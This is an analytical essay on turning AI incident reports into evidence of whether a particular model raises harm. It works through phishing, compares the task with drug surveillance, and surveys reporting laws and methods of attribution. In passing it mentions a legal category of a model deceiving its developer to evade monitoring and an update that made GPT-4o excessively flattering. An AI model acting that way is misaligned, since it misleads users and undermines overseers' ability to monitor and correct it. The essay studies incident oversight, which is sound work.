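# How regulators could tell from incident reports whether a particular AI model is raising harm

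## Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

Post-market surveillance means watching a product for harm after it has gone on sale. Medicines regulators have done it for decades because trials before approval are too small to catch rare side effects. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that such trials seldom enrol more than 3,000 people. Similar reporting is now beginning for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to report serious incidents, California has a narrower law for a handful of the most advanced developers, and New York's law follows in 2027. An expert group convened by California's governor also recommended adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). None of these measures comes with an agreed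 method for analysing the reports, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to provide in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

A company might release a new version of its language model, an AI system that writes text on request, and over the following months a regulator might receive three times as many reports of phishing that name the model. Phishing is fraud that uses messages, such as an email that looks like it comes from a bank, to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The increase in reports doesn't by itself show whether the new version caused it.

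Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a doubling of reported AI harms could come from more harmful systems, but could equally come from wider use, better detection or better reporting, and that nobody can tell these apart without knowing how many opportunities for harm there were.

### The terms

An **incident** is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm, whether or not anyone reports it. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive that draws largely on news stories, use much the same definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives an example of near harm in which a bank employee steps in as a victim is about to send money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. Legal definitions can be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu,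 Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened, which would exclude the bank case.

A **report** is a record of an alleged incident that reaches a database. One incident may produce no reports, one or many. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. A single entry can also represent thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but their estimate of the harms behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, presumably because three of the 2025 entries summarised warnings or company figures about many users. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to decide whether harm that one model spreads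 across many people is one incident or many.

**Exposure**, the denominator of any rate, is the amount of use or the number of people at risk from which harm could arise. For phishing, it might be the number of messages the model writes or the number of people who receive them, and these give different rates for the same set of victims. **Reporting propensity** is the probability that someone reports a harm that has occurred. **Attribution** means establishing whether AI played a part in a harm, which model and version was involved, and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

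A **signal** is a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but is not yet evidence of cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the word in this sense for drugs. Its staff guide (FDA, 2024) requires a suspected link to be likely enough "to justify further action to verify".

### What goes into a report count

Raw incident counts mix up how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how much exposure there is, and how readily people report. Mengesha and colleagues make this point, and so do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*; the two teams overlap, so this is one line of thought rather than two independent findings. A regulator asking about one particular model needs a fourth factor, which is whether the report names that model. Together they give an identity:

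**reports naming the model = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × probability that someone reports a harm × probability that the report names the model**

or, in symbols, R = E × h × p × a.

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of harms. Multiplying that by p gives the number that reach a database, and multiplying again by a gives the number filed under the right model. The result is the expected number of reports, and the actual number will vary around it by chance.

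Before using the identity, analysts must merge duplicate reports and remove reports that name the wrong model. If duplicates remain, p becomes the average number of reports per harm and can exceed one. A victim who blames the only chatbot she has heard of adds to R even though that chatbot did not cause the harm.

Here is the phishing case with invented numbers. For simplicity, every report names the correct model, so a = 1 throughout.

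| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms that people report | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Reports | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Reports triple, harms rise by half, and harm per use halves. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that phishing had tripled.

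A rise from 20 reports to 60 could have several causes. If people reported 2% of harms in both periods, harms rose from 1,000 to 3,000. That could happen because use tripled, or because use stayed flat and each use became three times as dangerous. In the second case, the model itself is the problem and limiting its spread would be a poor remedy. If instead the share of harms that people report rose from 2% to 6%, there were 1,000 harms in each period. A change in how often reports name the model can also triple the number that do. Suppose there were 20 reports in each period, and a quarter named the model in the first period and three quarters in the second, perhaps because police had started asking victims about AI. The number of reports naming the model would rise from five to 15.

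Dividing reports (R) by exposure (E) doesn't give the rate of harm (h), because the result is h × p × a, which also depends on p and a. Twenty reports over 10 million uses and sixty over 30 million both come to two per million. The ratio stays flat while the true rate of harm halves, because p × a doubles.

If p and a stay constant, they cancel when we compare two periods, and the ratio of reports equals the ratio of harms even if the database records only one harm in fifty. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason, since a stable bias distorts a trend very little. But the bias is least likely to be stable when a model is released, because journalists write about the new model and people start looking for it. Abraham and colleagues describe how fast this can happen. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post about fraud with deepfakes (AI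 imitations of a real person's face or voice), the Guardian ran a headline about a "study" that had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". People who read that are presumably more likely to recognise and report a fraud.

Reporting delays also make the comparison less reliable. The 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues examined were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. If phishing reports had a similar delay, many of those received in the first months after a new version's release would concern the version it replaced.

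Self-driving cars are also the exception, because regulators have the kind of data they would want. California requires companies testing them on public roads to file collision reports, and the state has records of the miles they drive autonomously. So E is known, p should be close to one, and h can be calculated by division. For phishing, neither E nor p is known, so analysts have to use substitutes for exposure.

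Even a regulator that somehow obtained every number in the table would still have to decide which one matters. Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into four categories, and they label a case with rising exposure and falling harm per use "Mitigating", which they read as a sign that safeguards are working. That is a fair description of the model, but there are still 500 additional victims, and a regulator whose job is to protect the public probably cares more about them than about the rate.

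The new version did not cause all 1,500 harms, because some of the fraudsters would otherwise have written their messages by hand or with the old version. If 1,400 of the victims would have lost their money anyway, the new version caused 100 of the losses. No term in the identity accounts for this **substitution** of AI for another way of causing the same harm. A regulator can use the identity to work back from reports to harms, but finding how many of those harms the release caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

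### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Drug regulators routinely work without knowing p or h, and their system is designed for that. Its main input is **spontaneous reporting**, in which a patient or doctor notices a problem after someone takes a medicine and chooses to tell the authorities, with no count of everyone who took it and was fine. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year across all the products it regulates, and the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the EU's database, gives nearly 1.8 million for 2025.

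The FDA warns users of its public dashboard that nobody has verified the reports, that many are duplicates, and that they cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs.

So the reports serve mainly to raise suspicions. Reviewers read individual reports, and software looks for **disproportionality**, which occurs when one kind of harm makes up a larger share of a product's reports than of other products' reports. This comparison is appealing largely because it needs no exposure figure. The FDA guide treats the results as "hypothesis generating" only, and says that the absence of a statistical excess does not show that a drug is safe.

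When a signal looks serious, reviewers write a case definition, a fixed set of criteria for what counts as the harm. They apply it to the reports, discard duplicates, and judge case by case whether the drug is a plausible cause. They may also divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions dispensed. The FDA calls the result a reporting ratio and says it is not an incidence rate because, as in the invented example, it still depends on the unknown share of harms that people report.

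The next step is to run studies with a proper denominator, the number of people who took the drug. The FDA's Sentinel system draws on insurance claims and health records for over 300 million people, according to FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* (CDER is the agency's drug centre). Those records show who took a drug and who later fell ill, whether or not anyone filed a report. In the same document, Gerald Dal Pan, the head of the surveillance office, says that a safety concern depends on evidence of an association that suggests cause, not on the absolute number of reports.

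Few potential signals are confirmed. In 2025 European Medicines Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, 27 of them from national authorities. A drug listed in FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* is still under evaluation, and the agency may conclude that there is no link and take no action. If it does find a link, the usual outcome is a changed label, a public warning or an order for more studies, and withdrawal is rare.

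### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The general sequence of collecting suspicions with little effort, screening them, and then closely investigating the few that remain works well enough for AI. The problem is the content of individual reports.

| | Drugs | AI models used for phishing | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of reports | Incomplete, unverified, often duplicated | The same | Yes |
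| Source of the denominator | Prescription and sales data | Usage records, mostly in the provider's hands | In part |
| Which product | A named product, often with dose and batch number | Often an unknown model | No |
| Stability of the product | The same molecule for years | Frequent updates, sometimes silent, under one name | No |
| Who reports | A patient or doctor who usually knows what the patient took | A victim who never saw the tool | No |
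| Nature of the harm | Mostly accidental | Deliberate, by an adversary who hides the tool and can switch models | Only for drug abuse |
| Checking a single case | Stop the drug and see whether the symptom fades | Nothing comparable | No |

Balendran and colleagues, who write mainly about AI in hospitals, propose that reports on AI should include version details, much as drug reports include a batch number. That is realistic in a hospital, where staff know which system they were using and regulators mostly approve "locked" systems that do not change after approval. But the email a phishing victim receives may not show that AI wrote it, let alone which version. The editors of the AI Incident Database ask for the name of the model "when known", and in fraud cases it will often be unknown.

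The last row of the table is important. Drug reviewers give a lot of weight to whether a symptom goes away when the patient stops taking the drug, and sometimes to whether it returns when the patient restarts. Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error as the AI counterpart. That works for a misread scan. In a phishing case, an investigator can show that a model is able to write the message, but a dozen other models could probably write it too.

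Drug regulators have some experience with deliberate harm, from the abuse of prescription medicines. According to the FDA guide, reports are a poor source on abuse because the events may happen outside the health system, only the person abusing the product knows what it was and the dose, and reviewers generally can't verify the account. The FDA therefore also uses other sources, such as poison-centre calls, surveys of people entering treatment and national death records.

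Unlike most people who abuse drugs, fraudsters try to defeat the surveillance system, or at least go wherever it is easiest to work. Suppose a gang defrauds 200 people a month with messages from one model, and the provider tightens its safeguards. The gang moves to a competitor's model and defrauds just as many people. Reports naming the original model dwindle and its harm per use drops, but the total number of victims stays the same.

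## Where the reports come from and what they leave out

As of December 2026, regulators can get reports about a particular AI model from two kinds of source. People and software compile public databases, mostly from news stories. AI companies also have to send some reports to governments, but these cover far fewer kinds of event and the public seldom sees them.

The table lists the main sources. "Provider" is the EU's word for a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market.

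| Source | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Public? | Model, version, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone; editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | None | Yes | Model when known; incident date |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that searches the news | Harm, or a hazard that could lead to it | None | Yes | Whatever the news story contains |
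| EU AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect yet) | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Draft form has a section on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | No | Model and incident dates; no separate entry for version |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | Incident date; no required entry for model |
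| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same kind of developer | California's definition | 72 hours | No | Incident date |

For most of these sources, the incident date is the best available estimate of when someone used the model. But the two dates can be weeks apart, and the date of use determines which version was involved.

### What the news-based databases contain

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. But Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of its top contributors come from civil society. They think independent databases lack support from industry and government, and often don't have the information people need to learn from an incident.

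The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its monitor in 2023. The monitor's software crawls the web for news about AI and classifies the stories it finds.

The two approaches produce very different counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,331 AI incidents involving children after removing duplicates. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC collection and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Some of that gap may come from how the team credited incidents that appeared in several collections. But a regulator who switched or added sources partway through a study could see reports rise many-fold even if the number of actual incidents had not changed.

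News stories also leave out details. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the coverage was too thin for Jiao and colleagues to say what kind of harm the child had suffered. Two people independently coded a sample for what had gone wrong, and their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually need about that much agreement to draw even tentative conclusions.

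These databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. For fraud, the bias is probably towards large losses. Wei and Heim open with a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam that made international news. A $300 loss to a phishing email is more likely to appear in a police complaint system such as the FBI's, if it is recorded at all. Some AI developers also publish accounts of misuse they have caught, but they choose which cases to describe.

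### Which reporting laws are in force

The EU has two separate reporting duties, and a regulator could easily overestimate how much either provides.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement or access to essential services, to report any serious incident. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for these rules.

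The EU effectively postponed that date when it published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, on 24 July 2026. Its text, in *AI Act Documents*, postpones the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 isn't on the list of postponed provisions, but the rules that define a high-risk system are. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026 but has had no systems to apply to. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

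The administrative side isn't ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in late July that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73. Only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified the Commission of their national contact points, and three more had done so provisionally. The draft reporting form has five sections, including one for data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*.

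Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of to a national authority. This should make incidents easier to count by putting more of the reports about one company's models in one place. Article 73 will probably still produce very few reports of phishing, because a chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system when fraudsters use it to write emails.

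Article 55 is more relevant and is in force. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, and the Omnibus did not delay it, according to the National Law Review. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

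The details are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories commit to reporting the model involved, the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. The Commission's form, published in November 2025, follows that list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. These are the best fields in any current AI law for attributing harm to a particular model.

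But it's unclear what companies have to report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing that the Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require a report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not require one for future incidents. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until the requirement is clearer, a company with cautious lawyers will file more reports than one with bold lawyers, even if their models are equally harmful.

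California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the law. Three involve harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. In the law, catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident. Neither law requires reports of ordinary phishing, however much of it one model writes.

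Few outsiders could analyse the mandatory reports anyway. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different bodies, with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure. Some incidents are also reported under other laws. A bank that suffers a major computer incident, for example, reports it under the EU's financial rules. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance would require a second report under the AI Act only if fundamental rights were involved.

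### A test of news reports against mandatory ones

If these gaps are stable over time, they may not matter to a regulator who only wants to know the trend. Abraham and colleagues tested this with self-driving cars. California requires collision filings within ten days and backs the requirement with penalties, so the filings can be used to check news reports. The team treated them as the closest available record of the truth and compared them with the AI Incident Database month by month.

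The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, although its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the filings reached 22.

The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation, 1.5%, is the share of the month-to-month variation in one series that the other accounts for. Because news can lag behind events, the team also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, with the news two months late, was 0.199, or 4% of the variation. None of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

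Next they sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level of incidents and the recent trend. They did this separately for each series. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, against the 9.7% that chance would produce. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

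This makes the news data look slightly worse than they are. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the filings had no empty months, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, which is still poor but more than the roughly eight matches expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues also ran an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found five in the filings and three in the database, but only February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. The team counts this as another failure. I put little weight on it either way, because every date falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the algorithm only considered every fifth month.

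 With about 14 dates to choose from, three breaks and five breaks placed at random would share about one.

Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collision filings fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average level of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, and neither was the change after any of the 17 events they examined, which included fatal crashes, new regulations and launches. Six of the 17 changes went in the direction the team expected and eight went in the opposite direction. A regulator who had a dangerous model withdrawn and then judged the effect by news coverage could easily conclude that the withdrawal had made things worse.

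It is less clear how far this generalises, partly because the two series count different things. The filings cover collisions in California, while the database includes incidents in other places, Tesla cars with a human driver supervising, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. This difference explains some of the disagreement between the two series.

The other is that the numbers are tiny. If there were ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists picked up 8% of them at random, the news would contain an average of 0.8 incidents a month. The monthly news count would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with the true count, because chance dominates such small counts. With 100 times as many collisions and the same proportional variation, the correlation would be about 0.98. So even unbiased reporting would have tracked collisions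 only moderately well in this test. The actual correlation of 0.123 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so small numbers probably explain only part of the shortfall.

Data on a more common harm would have less of this random noise, but the publicity bias would remain. Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which no mandatory record exists. They argue that the trend they found is reliable enough to use as a diagnostic because it persists when they change their model's settings. That gives some support to the statistics, but a trend caused by steadily growing media interest would also persist. AI phishing is also harder to identify, because a journalist can see that a crashed car was driving itself but usually can't see that a model wrote an email.

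The written reports may be more useful than the counts. By reading them, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Waymo's cars arrived in California, when Cruise expanded there and when it left. This evidence is only suggestive, because they already knew the history and did not ask an independent panel to do the same. The approach is also consistent with how drug regulators work.

### What a report would need to contain

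Under international rules, a drug safety report is valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Reporting forms also have fields for details such as the dose, the dates of treatment, the batch number, other medicines the patient took, and whether the reaction faded after the patient stopped taking the drug.

AI incident reports need a similar core of information. The list below is a proposed minimum for linking a harm to a model, with phishing as the test case.

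| Field | Counterpart in a drug report | Who could supply it for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and how serious it was | Reaction and outcome | Victim or bank |
| Country | Country | Victim or bank |
| Date of the harm | Date the reaction began | Victim or bank |
| Date someone used the model | Dates of treatment | Provider, or police with the fraudster's devices |
| Provider, model and exact version | Product name and batch number | Provider |
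| How the user reached the model (app, third-party product, private copy) | Roughly, where the patient got the drug | Provider or police |
| What the model did, and other tools used | Suspected drug and other medicines | Police or another investigator |
| Grounds for naming the model (logs, confession, detection software, guess) | Reporter's reasons for suspicion | Whoever names it |
| A copy of the message, and a case number | Case number, medical records | Victim, then the database |

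Dates are easy to neglect. Suppose a provider updates its model on 1 March. A fraudster uses the old version to write an email in February, the victim loses money on 10 March, and the report arrives in May. An analyst who knows only the dates of the loss and the report will wrongly blame the new version.

A report that identifies the model from a provider's logs should count for more than one that relies on a victim's guess.

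In a phishing case, the victim has the message and the AI provider has the usage records, so neither can complete the form alone. Unless someone matches the two, the field for the model version will usually be blank. Matching them would require providers to keep logs for long enough and search them on request. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging users' data raises privacy concerns, even when companies try to remove identities.

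### Whether reporting should be mandatory or confidential

The Cruise episode is the best argument for mandatory reporting, because the drop in collisions showed up in the data only when every company had to file. A duty with deadlines and penalties makes companies more likely to report and, more importantly for trends, keeps that likelihood steadier. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that eight had official or other reporting systems beyond independent databases.

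A mandate can only produce reports from people who know about the harm, though. A phishing victim complains to a bank or the police, and the model's provider may never hear of it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitoring, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were faults in the companies' own services, where monitoring should work best. Providers' monitoring would presumably catch a much smaller share of phishing cases.

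Wei and Heim propose collecting reports from several groups. In one emergency department they describe, staff supplied most of the useful reports, but patients, families and risk managers also helped identify incidents. For AI, this would mean separate reporting routes for providers, banks, police and the public, with a common format so that analysts could find duplicates.

Penalties can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim argue that few reporting systems manage both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, since people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. American aviation gets round this by running at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers alongside its enforcement powers. Voluntary reporting can work very well there. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's database,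 although nobody has to report them. But nobody is blamed for those collisions, and an AI company whose model helped to defraud people has much more reason to keep quiet, so a purely voluntary system for providers seems unlikely to work well.

Confidentiality makes people franker in their reports, protects victims, and keeps fraudsters from learning which of their methods investigators have noticed. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's conclusions. Abraham and colleagues could discover how badly the news data performed only because California's collision filings are public.

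Regulators could keep the reporter's identity and the case details confidential and publish the model, version, month of use and type of harm. The FDA's public dashboard does something similar for drugs without naming patients. California's law provides for an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027, which is too coarse to show whether anything changed when a particular model came out. Full anonymity, where even the regulator doesn't know who sent the report, would be a mistake for this purpose because investigators couldn't ask the reporter for the original email.

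## Deciding what counts as a case and which model was involved

Police, banks and victims use the word "phishing" for different things, so a regulator needs a written rule for which complaints to count. It then has to decide which of those cases to attribute to a particular model, which is much harder.

### Writing a case definition

Drug reviewers write a case definition before they count anything, and Mengesha and colleagues propose a format for doing the same with AI, called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). The analyst fills in each part to ask how many of these subjects, given this opportunity to come to harm, suffered this event in this period.

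In their main example, the subjects are conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. A person who has ten conversations therefore counts ten times, but would count once if the subjects were people.

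A definition for phishing could look like this.

| Part | Entry for phishing | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Adults living in the country | Companies, and victims abroad |
| Opportunity | Receiving a phishing email that someone wrote with version 2 of the model | Texts and phone calls; emails that AI only translated |
| Risk event | Losing money or giving away a password because of the email | Near misses, such as a click that led to no loss |
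| Timeframe | Each calendar month, by date of sending | Emails with no known sending date |

A looser definition of a case can make the count much larger. Suppose police receive 1,000 complaints about fraudulent emails in a month. In 400 of them, the victim lost money or gave away a password. Of those 400, 60 show some sign that AI wrote the email, and in six a provider's records identify version 2. A headline could give any of these four numbers as the month's "phishing" count.

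Real figures vary less than that, but still widely. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. About 62,000 involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, but only about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI. An analyst studying AI-assisted investment scams could defend using any of these counts, and the largest is about 17 times the smallest. Complaints of investment fraud rose by half from 2024 to 2025, but the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, so there is no earlier count of complaints mentioning AI to compare with.

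Changing which organisations are counted can reverse a trend. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed data breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall is mostly noise, partly because different organisations send Verizon data each year.

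The phishing definition should also make clear whether "wrote" includes translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT both to write messages to victims and to translate them. Counting translation would increase the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues tried a much broader definition, calling a cyberattack "AI-enabled" if the attacker used AI for anything at all. They then had to assume that practically every sophisticated attack on a financial firm qualified, so the definition no longer separated AI attacks from others.

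A definition can be too strict as well. The team's software sorts database entries into full matches, which fit the question, and partial matches, which fit some of it or are too vague to judge. If the question is about teenagers who died after a chatbot helped them plan suicide, an adult's death is a partial match. When partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the team suggests loosening the question. It also does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. A regulator would do well to choose one strict and one loose definition before looking at the data, and to report the results for both.

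People applying the same definition will still disagree. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to sort incidents involving injuries from self-driving cars and four to sort incidents involving chatbots. Average pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) on whether an incident fully matched the definition was 0.56 for cars and 0.68 for chatbots. People agreed more about whether the harmful event had happened (0.80 and 0.87) than about whether the subject fitted the definition (0.67 and 0.51). These figures are rough because so few people took part, but they suggest putting the most effort into defining the subject. For phishing, that would mean deciding in advance how to classify, say, a shop owner who pays a fraudster from a personal account.

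### Whether the fraudster used AI

The three questions that make up attribution need separate answers, because the available evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Evidence | Did the fraudster use AI? | Which model and version? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's belief | Weak | Almost none | None |
| Software that detects AI text | Good for large batches, weak for one email | Very little | None |
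| Watermark | Strong if present | Provider, perhaps version | None |
| Seized devices | Strong | Often strong | Some |
| Provider's account logs | Strong for its own models | Strong | Some |

Victims are poor judges of whether AI was involved. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies of phishing written by language models, and in several of them people did badly at telling AI messages from human ones. The FBI's count of 4,400 complaints depends on victims mentioning AI, and Mengesha and colleagues think the true number is higher.

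Detection software estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text, usually by learning from examples of human and AI writing or by measuring how predictable the wording is. Chen and colleagues found that the features of AI-written phishing also appear in harmless email and vary from model to model. A detector that catches one model's emails may therefore miss another's, and a positive result doesn't indicate fraud, because many honest companies write emails with AI. Detectors are more useful for estimating the AI share of a large batch, which is how Columbia University and the security company Barracuda used them on malicious emails.

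A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider's software adds to text by slightly favouring some words over others according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can test for the pattern, and a provider could use a different key for each model version. But a short email contains few words to test, and rewriting or translating it weakens the pattern. Finding no watermark proves very little, because many models don't add one. Provenance data, a signed record attached to a file and naming the tool that made it, can help with images and video, but a screenshot removes it and text pasted into an email doesn't carry it.

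Police who seize a fraudster's computer may find chat histories, saved instructions or a copy of the model itself. This is excellent evidence about that fraudster, but police only have it for the fraudsters they catch, who may not be typical.

### Which model and version it was

The text of an email rarely shows which version of a model wrote it. Successive versions share much of their training and tend to write alike, while the same version writes very differently depending on its instructions. The fraudster may also edit the email. Models from different companies can resemble one another because some developers train their models on a competitor's output. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, between May and July 2026 and using such material to train its Qwen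 models. If so, an email written by Qwen might look like one written by Claude.

A model's version can be hard to identify because a provider can change how the model behaves without changing its name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives two examples. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A month later, xAI's Grok chatbot began raising a false claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed the standing instructions xAI supplies with every conversation. Analysts therefore need the incident's date and the model's settings as well as its name.

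Provider logs can supply all of this. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack this information because it is sensitive, and recommend that developers keep activity logs and system documentation to share with investigators on request. The public instead sees developers' threat reports, which describe misuse that a company found and stopped.

Anthropic's latest report covers December 2025 to August 2026. It names the model families involved (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) but not always the versions. The sections on competitors copying Claude do name versions, such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Anthropic evidently could name them for fraud cases too. Anthropic also says that, apart from one of those copying cases, it found no misuse of its newer Fable and Mythos-class models. This doesn't show that the newer models cause less harm. They may have better safeguards, as Anthropic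 says they do against hacking, but fraudsters may also find the older models good enough. Anthropic describes the published cases as its most notable and novel, so they weren't meant to be representative.

OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network does not specify a model version. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own conversations that they may have contacted hundreds of people. Those conversations also mention victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI knew which tool the scammers used, but it could not verify those losses.

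An account with an AI company doesn't prove that AI produced the harmful material, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by people it had recruited. An analyst who counted every publication as AI-generated would have been wrong about many of them.

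Another problem with Anthropic's reports, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a developer sees misuse only of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose others to avoid being watched. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers tools from other companies as well as Google's own Gemini. That helps, but Google has no access to its competitors' account logs.

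### Open-weight models and resold access

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no provider has a log of what it wrote. Users can also retrain it, creating private variants with no official version number. If police seize the computer, they can compare the model file with the published one and identify it exactly. Otherwise the case will probably stay unattributed. A regulator relying on logs would therefore attribute harm mainly to the companies that keep good records and look hardest for misuse.

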